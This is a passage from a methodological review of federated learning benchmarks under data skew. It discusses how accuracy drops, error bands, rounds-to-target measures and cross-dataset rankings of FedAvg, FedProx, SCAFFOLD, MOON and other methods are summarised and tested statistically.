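The vertical scale affects how sensitive a dataset appears. The table below compares FedAvg at distances 0 and 0.9. The error ratio is the error rate at 0.9 divided by the error rate at 0. The last column divides the drop in accuracy by the gap between FedAvg's accuracy at distance 0 and the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of a model that always predicts the most common class.

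| Dataset | Fall in points | Error ratio | Share of the room lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 35.9 | 8.1 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 1.7 | 41% |
| Physionet | 16.6 | 1.4 | at least 31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.3 | 2.1 | 13% |

Covtype is the most sensitive on every scale. Fashion-MNIST is the least sensitive in points but the second most sensitive by error ratio, because its error rate started at only 9%. CIFAR-10 started with 34% errors, so 23 more points did not double them. The fall in points is the number of extra mistakes per hundred predictions, which is usually what a user cares about. Ratios show how much error the skew added relative to a dataset's original difficulty, but they become unstable when the starting error is close to zero. Reports should always include the raw accuracies so that readers can compute either measure.

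Jimenez and colleagues attribute Covtype's larger fall to its unbalanced classes. That is plausible, but Covtype is the only one of the four datasets listed as unbalanced, and it also differs from the others in its number of classes and type of data. Unequal client sizes may contribute too, because two of Covtype's seven classes make up 85% of its records, and dividing each class among clients makes their sizes very unequal. At the same alpha and without a rule on client sizes, the coefficient of variation of those sizes would be nearly twice that of a dataset with ten equal classes.

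The plot should show the majority-class rate as a line, because a curve cannot usefully be read below it. On balanced ten-class data, the line is at 10%. For Covtype, it is at 48.8%, since UCI's *Forest CoverType* (1998) lists 283,301 lodgepole pine records out of 581,012. At a distance of 0.9, MOON's 50.5% is hardly better than always answering "lodgepole pine", and FedAvg's 59.1% is about ten points better. FedAvg's 50.0% under the heaviest feature noise is also almost at the majority-class rate. A reader who assumed that rate was one in seven, or 14%, would think all these models had learned a lot.

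The rate has to come from the test labels themselves, and Physionet is an example of why. Jimenez and colleagues list the dataset as balanced, which would put the floor at 1/27, or 3.7%. But an earlier paper from the same group, *Application of federated learning techniques for arrhythmia classification using 12-lead ECG signals* (Jimenez Gutierrez, Hassan and colleagues, 2022), describes the labels as heavily unbalanced and evens them out by duplicating some recordings and dropping others. The later study's 2,095 test recordings are 5% of the 41,894 recordings the group had before this balancing, so the test set may well be unbalanced. The floor also depends on which diagnosis became the label, since a recording can have several. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* counts 60,373 diagnoses in 43,101 recordings. Without the test labels, we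 can't tell how far FedAvg's 41.4% is above the floor.

Methods cannot be ranked once their accuracy has fallen to about chance. When each client held one CIFAR-10 class in the *TCT* experiments, FedAvg scored 11.3%, FedProx 12.3% and SCAFFOLD 10.0%. In *Benchmarking Federated Learning and Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification* (2026), five clients with skewed labels trained a 3D shape classifier. Centralised training scored 92% on one dataset and 100% on the other, while four federated methods with an optimiser at the server fell to near-trivial accuracy. A method that collapses early can also look robust, because its accuracy can barely drop further at the next severity level.

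### Flat curves, crossing curves and the area beneath them

On Physionet, MOON falls by 19.3 points and FedAvg by 16.6, so FedAvg has the flatter curve. But MOON is more accurate at every severity tested, by 3.8 points at a distance of 0 and 1.1 at 0.9, so an operator would choose it at any of them. Some papers divide each curve by its starting value, which hides MOON's lead. FedAvg keeps 71% of its initial accuracy and MOON keeps 69%, so the less accurate method appears more robust. Some of MOON's lead may come from training for 100 rounds, compared with 40 for FedAvg.

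A flat curve is an advantage when it is also high. *TCT* introduces a method that first trains a network with FedAvg, then replaces it with a simpler approximation whose loss has no separate local minima, and trains that with SCAFFOLD. On CIFAR-100, the method's accuracy stayed between 68.4% and 69.7% from alpha = 0.5 to 0.001. SCAFFOLD alone was more accurate at 0.5 (71.1% against 69.7%) but scored only 49.9% at 0.001. The two curves cross between 0.5 and 0.1, so the better choice depends on which side of that point the real federation lies.

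A single average hides where two methods' curves cross. On Covtype, Power-of-Choice averages 81.8% over the five levels and FedAvg 81.7%, but Power-of-Choice leads by 1.8 points at a distance of 0.25 and 3.3 at 0.5, then trails by 2.9 at 0.75 and 1.8 at 0.9. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the crossing at a distance of about 0.63.

The area under the curve is a common summary that accounts for uneven spacing between levels. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the experimenter multiplies the distance between them by the average of the two accuracies, then adds up the results and divides by the total width of the axis. On Covtype, this gives Power-of-Choice 85.1 and FedAvg 84.5. Power-of-Choice's lead grows because the 0.9 level, where both methods do worst, now counts for less. If the experimenter instead averages only the three most severe levels, FedAvg leads 73.9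 to 73.4.

These results disagree because each summary weights the severity levels differently. Using the area over Hellinger distance assumes that equal intervals of Hellinger distance are equally likely, and using the area over the logarithm of alpha assumes the same for equal intervals of log alpha. If the experimenter knows roughly how skewed the intended federation is, the accuracy at that level is a better guide than any area. If not, the area can be reported alongside the full curves, provided the experimenter fixed the axis and its end points before seeing the results.

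### Error bands

The band around a curve can show at least four different things, and many captions do not specify which. In the plots of Seo and colleagues, it covers the range from the lowest to the highest of three runs. If the runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average width of a band over three runs is:

| Band | Width |
|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | $1.0\sigma$ |
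| Lowest to highest | $1.7\sigma$ |
| Mean ± standard deviation | $1.8\sigma$ |
| 95% confidence interval | $4.4\sigma$ |

A band from the lowest to the highest result widens as you add runs, even though the average becomes more certain, so it suits a plot of three runs better than one of ten. With three runs, the band has a 75% chance of containing the true median.

On Covtype, FedAvg's standard deviation over ten partitions grows from 0.06 points at a distance of 0 to 8.7 at 0.9. The 95% interval around its average at 0.9 is about 53% to 65%, which excludes the majority-class rate. MOON's interval is about 47% to 54%, which includes it. At 0.75, MOON's standard deviation is 12.7 points, probably because it collapsed on some partitions and not on others. Plotting each partition as a separate dot would show this split, which a symmetrical band can't show.

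Given the bands, the evidence that Power-of-Choice beats FedAvg under mild skew is good, but the evidence that it loses under severe skew is weak. If the two methods' scores are treated as unrelated, its lead is about four standard errors at 0.25 and more than two at 0.5, while its deficit is 1.4 standard errors at 0.75 and less than half of one at 0.9. A paired comparison would probably give a clearer answer, but it cannot be calculated from the printed averages. For a comparison of two methods, the most useful extra plot shows the paired lead at each level with its confidence interval.

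### The centralised and local-only lines

The centralised baseline helps separate the drop caused by federating from the drop caused by skew. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg is 27.3 points below centralised training at a distance of 0.9. The gap is already 4.4 points on the IID split, and skew adds the other 22.9. On Covtype, the gap on the IID split is only 0.7 points. A plot that shows only the gap to centralised training would combine the two drops.

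Federated training can score above the centralised line. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026), on detecting mind wandering in online learners, describes datasets on which federated training matched or beat centralised training. It attributes this to repeated local updates making training less sensitive to the initial weights. However, the centralised runs also ended with a higher training loss and varied more between seeds, so they may have needed better tuning. Seo and colleagues state that they did not tune their centralised baseline for its best performance. It reached about 68% on CIFAR-10, while their federated model reached 71.3% on an IID split once they reduced the batch size. If a federated method easily exceeds the centralised baseline, that baseline needs its own search for a learning rate and batch size before it can serve as a reference.

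The local-only line shows whether a client gains anything by joining, so it belongs on a plot of accuracy on clients' own data. Jimenez and colleagues report no local-only baseline, so their curves show how much accuracy the shared model loses but not whether clients would do better alone. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), which fine-tunes pretrained models under extreme skew, includes a control without aggregation. It also reports that when clients have little data, personalising the models loses most of the worst-off client's gain from federation.

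### Counting rounds to a target

Skew can slow training as well as lower final accuracy, so many papers also plot the number of rounds needed to reach a target. Jimenez and colleagues set the target at 90% of the best accuracy that each method reached at each level. On CIFAR-10, the rounds needed were:

| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
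| Rand | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| MOON | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

The number of rounds a method takes to reach 90% of its best accuracy is a misleading measure of slowdown, because the target depends on the method's own score. FedAvg took 5 rounds on the IID split and 15 at the most severe level, which looks like a threefold slowdown. But if its best accuracy was close to the reported average, the target fell from about 60% to about 39%, and FedAvg never came near 60% at the most severe level. Comparisons between methods have the same flaw. Rand looks one round faster than FedAvg at 0.9, but its target was about 37% instead of 39%. A model that never learns anything would reach 90% of its best accuracy in the first round.

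Using the same target for every method avoids this. *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (2026) compares the time and network traffic that five methods needed to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 65% on non-IID data. On the Food-101 photographs, its own method, which first pretrains the model on synthetic images, needed 7.4 MB of traffic, while the others needed between 262 MB and 13.7 GB. Traffic doesn't include the time spent generating the images and pretraining on them, so total training time should be reported with it.

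A common target accuracy has to be low enough for most methods to reach and high enough to be useful. On the CIFAR-10 curves of Jimenez and colleagues, 50% would work for all five methods up to a distance of 0.75, where the lowest average is 55.3%. At 0.9, no method averages more than 44.3%, and the correct entry is "not reached in 40 rounds" (or 100, for MOON). Leaving these cases out, or replacing them with the number of the final round, would make the slowest methods look faster than they are. Reporting results for two targets, one low and one high, shows more than reporting them for one. Accuracy also jumps between rounds under severe skew, so a method can reach a target once by luck. Requiring the average of the last five rounds to reach the target is a simple way to avoid counting such cases.

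### Pretrained models and the shape of the curve

Severity tests usually start from random weights, but in practice many federations would start from a model pretrained on public data. The evidence on how pretraining affects the curve seems contradictory.

Jimenez and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 sweep with two pretrained image networks, EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV2, which they chose because both classify better than the small network trained from scratch. Under extreme label skew, both did worse than the small network.

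Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found almost the opposite in *Where to Begin?*. They compared nine combinations of client and server methods on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and two text datasets, starting from random and from pretrained weights. Pretraining raised accuracy, narrowed the differences between methods and changed their ranking. It also considerably reduced the gap between IID and non-IID data, and extra local epochs no longer reduced final accuracy. In *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2022) also found that pretraining narrows the gap to centralised training, especially when clients' data differ strongly.

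The most likely explanation is that the studies trained different parts of the network. In Jimenez and colleagues' transfer-learning runs, clients updated only the last layers, which the researchers blame for the poor results. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues started from the pretrained weights and let the rest of the network adapt.

The last layer matters because label skew affects it directly. A client with only cats and dogs trains its output layer to give every other class a low score. *HE-OFT* (2026) describes this in a system that fine-tunes a shared pretrained model in a single round. When each client held a few of 77 classes, averaging the updates suppressed every class that some client lacked, even though every client started from the same model.

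*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) trained networks with FedAvg, then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer on 200 balanced examples. At alpha = 0.05, this raised accuracy from 34.2% to 42.9% with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and from 76.7% to 86.3% with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. On IID splits, it changed accuracy by less than a point. The output layer therefore accounted for about a third of the accuracy lost to skew on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds on Fashion-MNIST. Clients that train only the last layers are training the part of the network where this damage is concentrated.

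Training the whole network from pretrained weights also makes the clients' updates more alike. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues found that updates from random weights pointed in almost unrelated directions. The loss surface was also smoother at the pretrained start, which makes large steps safer. On CIFAR-10, its largest curvature was 662 there, compared with 4,843 at the random start. The pretrained model did not always begin with a lower loss, so a head start in accuracy cannot fully explain the benefit of pretraining. *Initialization Matters* offers a theoretical account of the effect in two-layer networks.

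The studies also differ in several ways, so it is hard to attribute the disagreement to any one cause. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each starting point, ran most comparisons with one local epoch instead of ten, and trained for 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 instead of 40. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from each batch and can therefore pick up a client's skew. Severity probably does not explain the disagreement, because the two studies used similarly severe splits. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues used Hsu's recipe with alpha = 0.1, which gives about 1.1 effective classes per client if their code follows it exactly, and the most severe split of Jimenez and colleagues gives about 1.3.

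A direct test would train one pretrained network on one set of partitions twice, once updating only the last layer and once updating every layer, with the learning rate tuned for each. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating new methods from both random and pretrained weights. The centralised and local-only lines then need the same starting weights as the federated curves. Otherwise, a pretrained federated model may appear to close a gap that pretraining would have closed without federation.

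## Comparing methods across datasets

A severity test on several datasets gives every method one curve per dataset, but readers usually want a single ranking. The rule that combines the datasets can decide which method comes first. Morafah and colleagues' comparison of six methods that train a global model, each run three times in two settings, is a small example. One of the six, FedDF, was not described earlier. Its server averages the clients' models, then trains the result further to match the clients' average predictions on a public dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by four summaries calculated from it.

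| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean rank | Largest gap to the best method | Worst result against FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 44.89 | 56.47 | 50.7 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| FedProx | 46.01 | 56.85 | 51.4 | 1.5 | 10.8 | +0.4 |
| FedNova | 44.59 | 53.20 | 48.9 | 4.0 | 12.3 | -3.3 |
| SCAFFOLD | 56.85 | 51.71 | 54.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | -4.8 |
| MOON | 45.60 | 50.23 | 47.9 | 4.0 | 11.3 | -6.2 |
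| FedDF | 27.43 | 30.24 | 28.8 | 6.0 | 29.4 | -26.2 |

SCAFFOLD has the highest mean accuracy and stays closest to the best method. FedProx has the best mean rank and is the only method that beats FedAvg in both settings. Someone who favoured either method could therefore choose a summary that supports it.

Setting 1 uses CIFAR-10, the LeNet-5 network, 100 clients with ten per round, five local epochs, and clients that each hold eight of the ten classes. Setting 2 uses CIFAR-100, the larger ResNet-9, 20 clients with four per round, ten local epochs, and a Dirichlet split at alpha = 0.5. The settings differ in dataset, network, number of clients, participation rate, local epochs and type of skew, and any of these could have caused the reversal between SCAFFOLD and FedProx. So although clients in Setting 2 hold a smaller share of the classes, the results don't show that SCAFFOLD suits mild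 skew and FedProx suits severe skew.

SCAFFOLD's performance relative to FedAvg can differ between datasets even when alpha is the same. In the ten-client experiments of Yang and colleagues, all at alpha = 0.1, SCAFFOLD was about level with FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but 5.6 points below it on CIFAR-100, where they also used a larger network. Showing that severity caused a change in ranking requires testing several severity levels on each dataset with everything else fixed.

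### What each summary assumes

Mean accuracy gives a point the same value on every dataset. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, the standard reference on this subject, calls such averages meaningless when the results are not comparable, but allows them for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals. One very good or very bad result can also outweigh the rest. SCAFFOLD's 2.9-point lead in mean accuracy comes entirely from the first setting, which it won by 10.8 points. Averaging each method's lead over FedAvg leaves the order unchanged, because it subtracts the same number from every method's mean.

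Counting wins ignores their margins. SCAFFOLD and FedProx have one win each, but FedProx beat FedAvg in the second setting by only 0.4 points, about one standard error. Some researchers therefore count only statistically significant wins. Demšar argues against this with a thought experiment in which algorithm A beats B on all of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. A would have no significant wins, although chance could hardly explain its winning every time.

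Mean rank assumes only that the scores on each dataset can be put in order, so it can combine accuracy on one dataset with AUC on another. But it ignores how far apart the scores are, and it depends on which other methods are in the table. In the first setting, FedProx came directly behind SCAFFOLD. In the second, FedProx ranked ahead of SCAFFOLD, with FedAvg and FedNova between them, which put SCAFFOLD fourth. Without FedAvg and FedNova, SCAFFOLD and FedProx would tie at a mean rank of 1.5. Adding three weakened versions of SCAFFOLD that scored 50% in both settings to the full table would worsen FedProx's mean rank to 3.0, and SCAFFOLD would lead with 2.5.

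In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) compared published results for time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. Replacing one classifier reversed the order of two others whose scores had not changed. The paper recommends a matrix of pairwise comparisons, in which the result for two methods does not depend on which other methods the study includes.

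Another proposal, *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026), keeps the ranks but adjusts them for the size of the score differences. It multiplies each rank by a weight, which is the range of scores on that dataset divided by the method's distance from the worst score. The paper shows why ranks need adjusting with invented scores for three methods on 40 datasets. Method A scores 81% against B's 80% on 30 datasets, but 10% against 95% on the other ten. A has the better mean rank, 1.25 against 1.75, but its mean accuracy is about 20 points lower.

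The weight still depends on which methods are present, because it is calculated from the worst method's result. On the two settings above, FedProx scores 2.1 and SCAFFOLD 3.0 (lower is better). Without FedDF, which came last in both settings, the scores become 9.1 and 9.4, nearly a tie.

Dividing by a baseline's score is a common way to make datasets comparable, but which method looks better can depend on whether the ratio uses accuracy or error. Suppose method A has accuracies of 95% and 40% on two datasets and the baseline has 90% and 44%. By the geometric mean of the ratios, A's accuracy is 2% lower than the baseline's, but its error rate is also 27% lower, because halving the error from 10% to 5% on the first dataset outweighs the increase from 56% to 60% on the second. Demšar points out that taking a geometric mean of ratios is the same as averaging their logarithms, so it assumes that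 ratios, rather than percentage points, are comparable across datasets.

Worst-case summaries suit an operator who cannot tell in advance which dataset resembles the real federation. A method's lowest raw accuracy mostly reflects which dataset is hardest, so it is more useful to compare the method with others on each dataset. SCAFFOLD does better when methods are judged by their largest gap to the best method, while FedProx does better when they are judged by their worst result relative to FedAvg. The comparison with FedAvg is more relevant to an operator who already runs it and wants to avoid losing accuracy by switching. Each worst-case value comes from a single dataset, so it is noisier than an average and needs more repeated runs.

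A performance profile shows wins and worst cases together. Let $a_{i,m}$ be method $m$'s accuracy on dataset $i$, and $b_i$ the best accuracy of any method there. The profile is the share of the $N$ datasets on which the method comes within $\tau$ points of the best:

$$\rho_m(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : b_i-a_{i,m}\le\tau\,\}.$$

A method's profile, plotted against $\tau$, starts at its share of wins and reaches 1 at its largest gap. The profiles for SCAFFOLD and FedProx both start at 0.5, but SCAFFOLD's reaches 1 at 5.1 points and FedProx's at 10.8. For the number of rounds to a target accuracy, the profile uses the ratio to the fastest method instead of a gap. If a method never reaches the target on some dataset, its curve stays below 1, so there is no need to make up a number of rounds for it. Like a mean rank, the profile can change when another method is added or removed.

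Some conclusions don't require a summary across datasets. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) suggests identifying the Pareto-optimal methods, those that no other method matches or beats in every setting. FedProx beats FedAvg, FedNova, MOON and FedDF in both settings, so only FedProx and SCAFFOLD remain. The choice between them depends on which setting is closer to the intended use.

### Win counts in NIID-Bench

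NIID-Bench (Li et al., 2021) was the first broad comparison of this kind. It compared FedAvg, FedProx, SCAFFOLD and FedNova on nine datasets, with three trials of each setting. Five of the datasets contain images, one (FCUBE) contains synthetic points, and three are tabular. All ten clients (four on FCUBE) took part in each of 50 rounds and trained for ten local epochs per round. The table gives the number of settings in which each method had the highest accuracy.

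| Skew | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label (22 settings) | 8 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Feature (6 settings) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Quantity (7 settings) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| None (IID) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The table supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that no algorithm wins in all cases. FedProx won most often under label and quantity skew, and SCAFFOLD won most often under feature skew and on IID splits. The counts are weaker evidence of which method suits each kind of skew.

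Each row has more wins than settings because tied methods all get a win. Under feature skew, all four methods scored 88.1% on SVHN, so each got a win. On FCUBE and FEMNIST, the best and worst methods differed by 0.1 points. These three settings account for eight of the feature-skew row's 14 wins. Under quantity skew on Covtype, FedAvg scored 88.1%, FedProx 84.6%, SCAFFOLD 63.2% and FedNova 51.2%. FedNova's score is about as good as guessing on this two-class version of the data. FedAvg gets one win for beating FedNova by 37 points here, the same as each method gets for tying on SVHN.

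FedProx also had an advantage in tuning. Li and colleagues ran it with four values of its penalty and reported the best result, while its rivals had no extra setting to tune. If all the methods were equally good and results differed only by chance, FedProx would have four of the seven draws and would come first in about 57% of settings. It came first or tied for first in 19 of the 35 non-IID settings (54%), so the count alone does not show whether FedProx was a better method or just better tuned. Its wins were not necessarily luck, since chance cannot explain the collapses of FedNova, for instance, and four runs with different penalties are not four equal draws.

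### What later benchmarks found

Later comparisons also found no overall winner and found FedAvg hard to beat consistently. In Morafah and colleagues' second setting, FedAvg beat four of the five methods designed to improve on it. The hospital comparison by Tertulino and colleagues is a partial exception, since SCAFFOLD came first in both federations, but by less than 0.01 in AUC.

Personalised methods show the same pattern more sharply. Morafah and colleagues compared 12 of them on CIFAR-10 with three classes per client and on CIFAR-100 at alpha = 0.1. The table gives five of the results as average percentage accuracy on clients' own data.

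| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned FedAvg | 69.3 | 49.0 |
| PerFedAvg | 76.0 | 2.3 |
| APFL | 68.9 | 55.2 |
| SubFedAvg | 70.0 | 49.8 |
| pFedMe | 10.0 | 2.1 |

PerFedAvg, which trains the global model to adapt quickly to each client, came first on CIFAR-10 but barely learned on CIFAR-100. APFL, which mixes a global and a local model, came first on CIFAR-100 but finished slightly behind fine-tuned FedAvg on CIFAR-10. Of the 11 other methods, only SubFedAvg beat fine-tuned FedAvg on both datasets, and its margins were less than a point and within the variation between runs.

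Scores such as pFedMe's 10% probably reflect failed training more than a weak method. A client with three classes can get 33% by guessing among them, whereas an untrained ten-class model would score 10%. Mean rank counts such a failure as an ordinary last place, while a failure can dominate mean accuracy. It is more informative to check that the settings suit the dataset and then report the number of failures separately.

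### Testing differences in mean rank

Demšar recommends a sequence of tests to check whether differences in mean rank are larger than chance would produce. The paper's worked example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 datasets. The mean rank is 3.143 for the plain version, 2.000 with the setting *m* tuned, 2.893 with *cf* tuned, and 1.964 with both tuned.

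**The Friedman test** checks whether the methods differ at all. If all $k$ methods were equally good, every mean rank $R_j$ would be close to $(k+1)/2$, here 2.5. The test adds up the departures from that value over $N$ datasets:

$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

With $N=14$ datasets and $k=4$ versions, the Friedman statistic $\chi_F^2$ is 9.28. Demšar uses a less conservative statistic, $F_F=(N-1)\chi_F^2/\big(N(k-1)-\chi_F^2\big)$, which is 3.69. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 2.85, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the four versions perform equally well.

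**The Nemenyi test** compares every pair. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

For four methods, the constant $q$ is 2.569, which gives a critical difference of 1.25. The best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so no pair differs significantly in this test, even though the Friedman test detected a difference among the four.

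**Holm's correction** controls the chance of a false positive when a study makes several comparisons. It applies to any set of p-values, and it is more useful when the study set out to compare one baseline with the other methods, which reduces the example from six comparisons to three. Dividing each difference in mean rank by its standard error, $\sqrt{k(k+1)/6N}=0.488$, gives a z-score, and from it a p-value. The correction sorts the p-values in ascending order and compares them with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05.

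| Plain version against | Difference in mean rank | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings tuned | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.017 | yes |
| *m* tuned | 1.14 | 0.019 | 0.025 | yes |
| *cf* tuned | 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.050 | no |

The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats all later comparisons as not significant. The same ranks therefore give two significant differences here and none under the Nemenyi test. Researchers have to choose between the two designs before seeing the results. A paper that compares one proposed method with five baselines can use the second design, with the new method in place of the plain version.

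The Nemenyi test is known to miss real differences when there are few datasets. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) proposes other procedures for comparing all pairs, but no procedure can make up for having very few datasets. For the six global methods and two settings in Morafah and colleagues' study, $q$ is 2.850 and the critical difference is 5.3. The mean ranks of six methods can differ by at most 5, so no result could have been significant. To detect a difference of one rank, such as the one between FedProx and SCAFFOLD, the study would have needed 57 datasets, or 22 if it had compared only four methods.

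Many researchers now compare each pair of methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the two methods, then compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. Larger differences count for more, and other methods cannot affect the p-value. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six datasets, because a method that wins on all of five datasets has an exact two-sided p-value of $2/2^5$, or 0.0625. With Holm's correction for four baselines, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0125, which requires at least eight datasets.

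With Holm's correction, whether two methods differ significantly still depends partly on which other methods are included. A clearly inferior method produces very small p-values, which are tested and rejected first, so the remaining pairs face looser thresholds than they would if a close competitor had taken its place. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues showed that adding a weakened copy of one method could change whether the original differed significantly from another method. They also warn that significance does not measure the size of a difference, since a consistent advantage of 0.01 points over many datasets can produce a very small p-value. Reports should therefore include the differences in accuracy alongside the test results.

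### Several levels of one dataset are not separate trials

A test on four datasets at six severity levels gives 24 results per method, but $N$ in the critical difference formula should be 4. As Demšar stresses, $N$ is the number of independent datasets, because the tests measure whether a method's advantage carries over from one dataset to another. With five methods, entering $N=24$ instead shrinks the critical difference from 3.05 to 1.25, so differences that were far from significant can appear significant.

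The severity levels of one dataset share the same images, classes, network and usually the same tuned settings, so whatever favours a method on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1 probably also favours it at 0.3. In the severity curves of Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, MOON beat FedAvg at all five levels of the heart recordings, which would be five wins if each level were counted separately, but it lost at the three most severe levels of the forest data.

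Extra severity levels add little independent evidence when results within a dataset are strongly correlated. If results at different levels of one dataset have a correlation of $r$, a standard formula gives $L$ levels the weight of $L/(1+(L-1)r)$ independent results. With six levels and $r=0.8$, each dataset counts as 1.2 independent results, so four datasets count as 4.8 instead of 24. Because $r$ varies between methods and is hard to estimate from a few datasets, it is safer to count each dataset once.

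The experimenter gives each method one score per dataset and then ranks the methods. The score can be the accuracy at the severity level closest to the intended federation, or a pre-specified summary of the curve. The experimenter can instead compare the methods separately at each level, with $N$ equal to the number of datasets each time, to see whether the ranking changes with severity. Holm's correction should then cover the comparisons at all levels.

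Extra partitions and training seeds don't increase $N$ either. They make the score on each dataset more reliable, and the tests assume reliable scores. Demšar knew of no test that could properly use repeated runs on overlapping data as additional observations. Critical-difference diagrams, which order methods by mean rank and join those that don't differ significantly, need a caption that states what $N$ counts. Yang and colleagues drew separate diagrams for SVHN and CIFAR-10, so the overlapping intervals in each diagram apply only to that dataset.

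The problem also affects win counts. NIID-Bench has 35 non-IID settings but only nine datasets, and four ten-class image datasets account for 16 of the 22 label-skew settings. A method that suits small image classifiers can therefore win many settings on those four datasets.

### What a set of image datasets represents

Even with the right $N$, rank tests treat the datasets as a random sample of the tasks that matter, but researchers choose benchmarks because they are familiar, small and easy to download. Three of the nine datasets in NIID-Bench contain images of digits (MNIST, SVHN and FEMNIST), so a plain average gives digit recognition a third of the weight.

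*Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) found a narrow choice of datasets in 51 studies of federated distillation from 2020 to 2025. In this approach, participants learn from each other's predictions on shared reference data, not only from averaged parameters. MNIST appeared in 17 studies, CIFAR-10 in 14, CIFAR-100 in nine and Fashion-MNIST in eight. Only one or two used data on the scale of ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Gains were much smaller in studies that tested Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet than in those that used simpler images.

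The federations were also small. The median study had ten clients, and only five of the 51 studies had more than 50 clients, although two thirds of the studies were about cross-device federations. A result on ten simulated clients is weak evidence about a federation of thousands of phones, even if the study includes many datasets.

Adding datasets helps only if they differ in ways that matter for the intended use. Five more sets of small photographs would lower the p-value without broadening the conclusion. Text, tabular data or medical recordings would be a stronger test. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* argues that a benchmark's conclusions hold only for the methods, types of data and measures it includes. Two checks that take little extra work show how much a ranking depends on the choice of datasets. The experimenter can recompute the ranking with each dataset left out in turn, and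 can report results separately for each type of data. If leaving out one dataset changes which method ranks first, the experimenter should report that.

Studies can also use the same dataset name for different tasks. Covtype has two classes in NIID-Bench and seven in the experiments of Jimenez and colleagues, so the two sets of Covtype results are not directly comparable.

### When every study reports a gain

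All 51 studies in the review by Freire and colleagues reported gains over baselines that average parameters, such as FedAvg. This is weak evidence of how often distillation helps, because researchers rarely publish a method that loses to FedAvg. If only one in ten ideas succeeded and only the successes reached a journal, every published study would still report a gain.

Researchers also choose the conditions of the comparison. The Dirichlet alphas that the review lists range from 0.01 to 100, and the number of clients from 2 to 179. Some studies compared their method with FedAvg alone, and others with several recent competitors. Researchers can choose a level of skew where their method does well, tune that method more than the baselines, and report results from a favourable round. They can do this without bad faith, and the effects can be as large as many published gains.

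The size of distillation's gains is more informative than their direction. According to the review, its advantage over FedAvg grows from about 1 to 3% at alpha = 1 to about 8 to 30% at alphas of 0.1 or less. Publication bias alone would not obviously produce this pattern, so the pattern is some evidence that distillation helps most when clients differ severely. An untuned baseline could also produce it, because the range of learning rates that work for FedAvg narrows as skew increases. Retuning FedAvg at each level of skew would distinguish between the two explanations.

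Morafah and colleagues, by contrast, found that FedDF, an early and widely cited distillation method, finished last in both of their settings, 17.5 and 26.2 points below FedAvg. They were not promoting any of the six methods, so they had less reason to favour one. But FedDF depends on a public dataset that resembles the clients' data, and a poor match or poor tuning could explain much of the gap. Their findings don't refute the 51 positive results, but they do show that the gains may not hold in other settings.

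Independent reruns could settle such disagreements, but only 11 of the 51 studies (22%) released their code. None released all of its synthetic reference data, the artificial examples on which the models exchange predictions, so a new team would have to generate its own and could not tell whether a different result came from the method or the data.

Published results are less biased for methods other than the one a paper proposes. Researchers who propose a third method have little reason to favour FedProx over FedAvg or the reverse, so their comparison of those two is more trustworthy than either one's loss to the new method. Pooling such comparisons across papers requires similar splits, client counts and training budgets. Freire and colleagues could not pool the studies' results at all because the protocols differed too much.

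## Whether artificial splits predict real federations

Most of the rankings above come from public datasets that researchers divided among simulated clients. Someone who runs a real federation needs to know whether a method that works on such a split would also work on data from real phones or hospitals.

Li and colleagues chose artificial splits over real federated datasets for NIID-Bench. With an artificial split, the experimenter can set and measure the imbalance and change the number of clients, whereas a real federated dataset usually comes with one fixed federation. Privacy rules also make good real datasets hard to get, and popular public datasets already have well-known centralised results. Li and colleagues concede that artificial splits may miss the complexity of real data.

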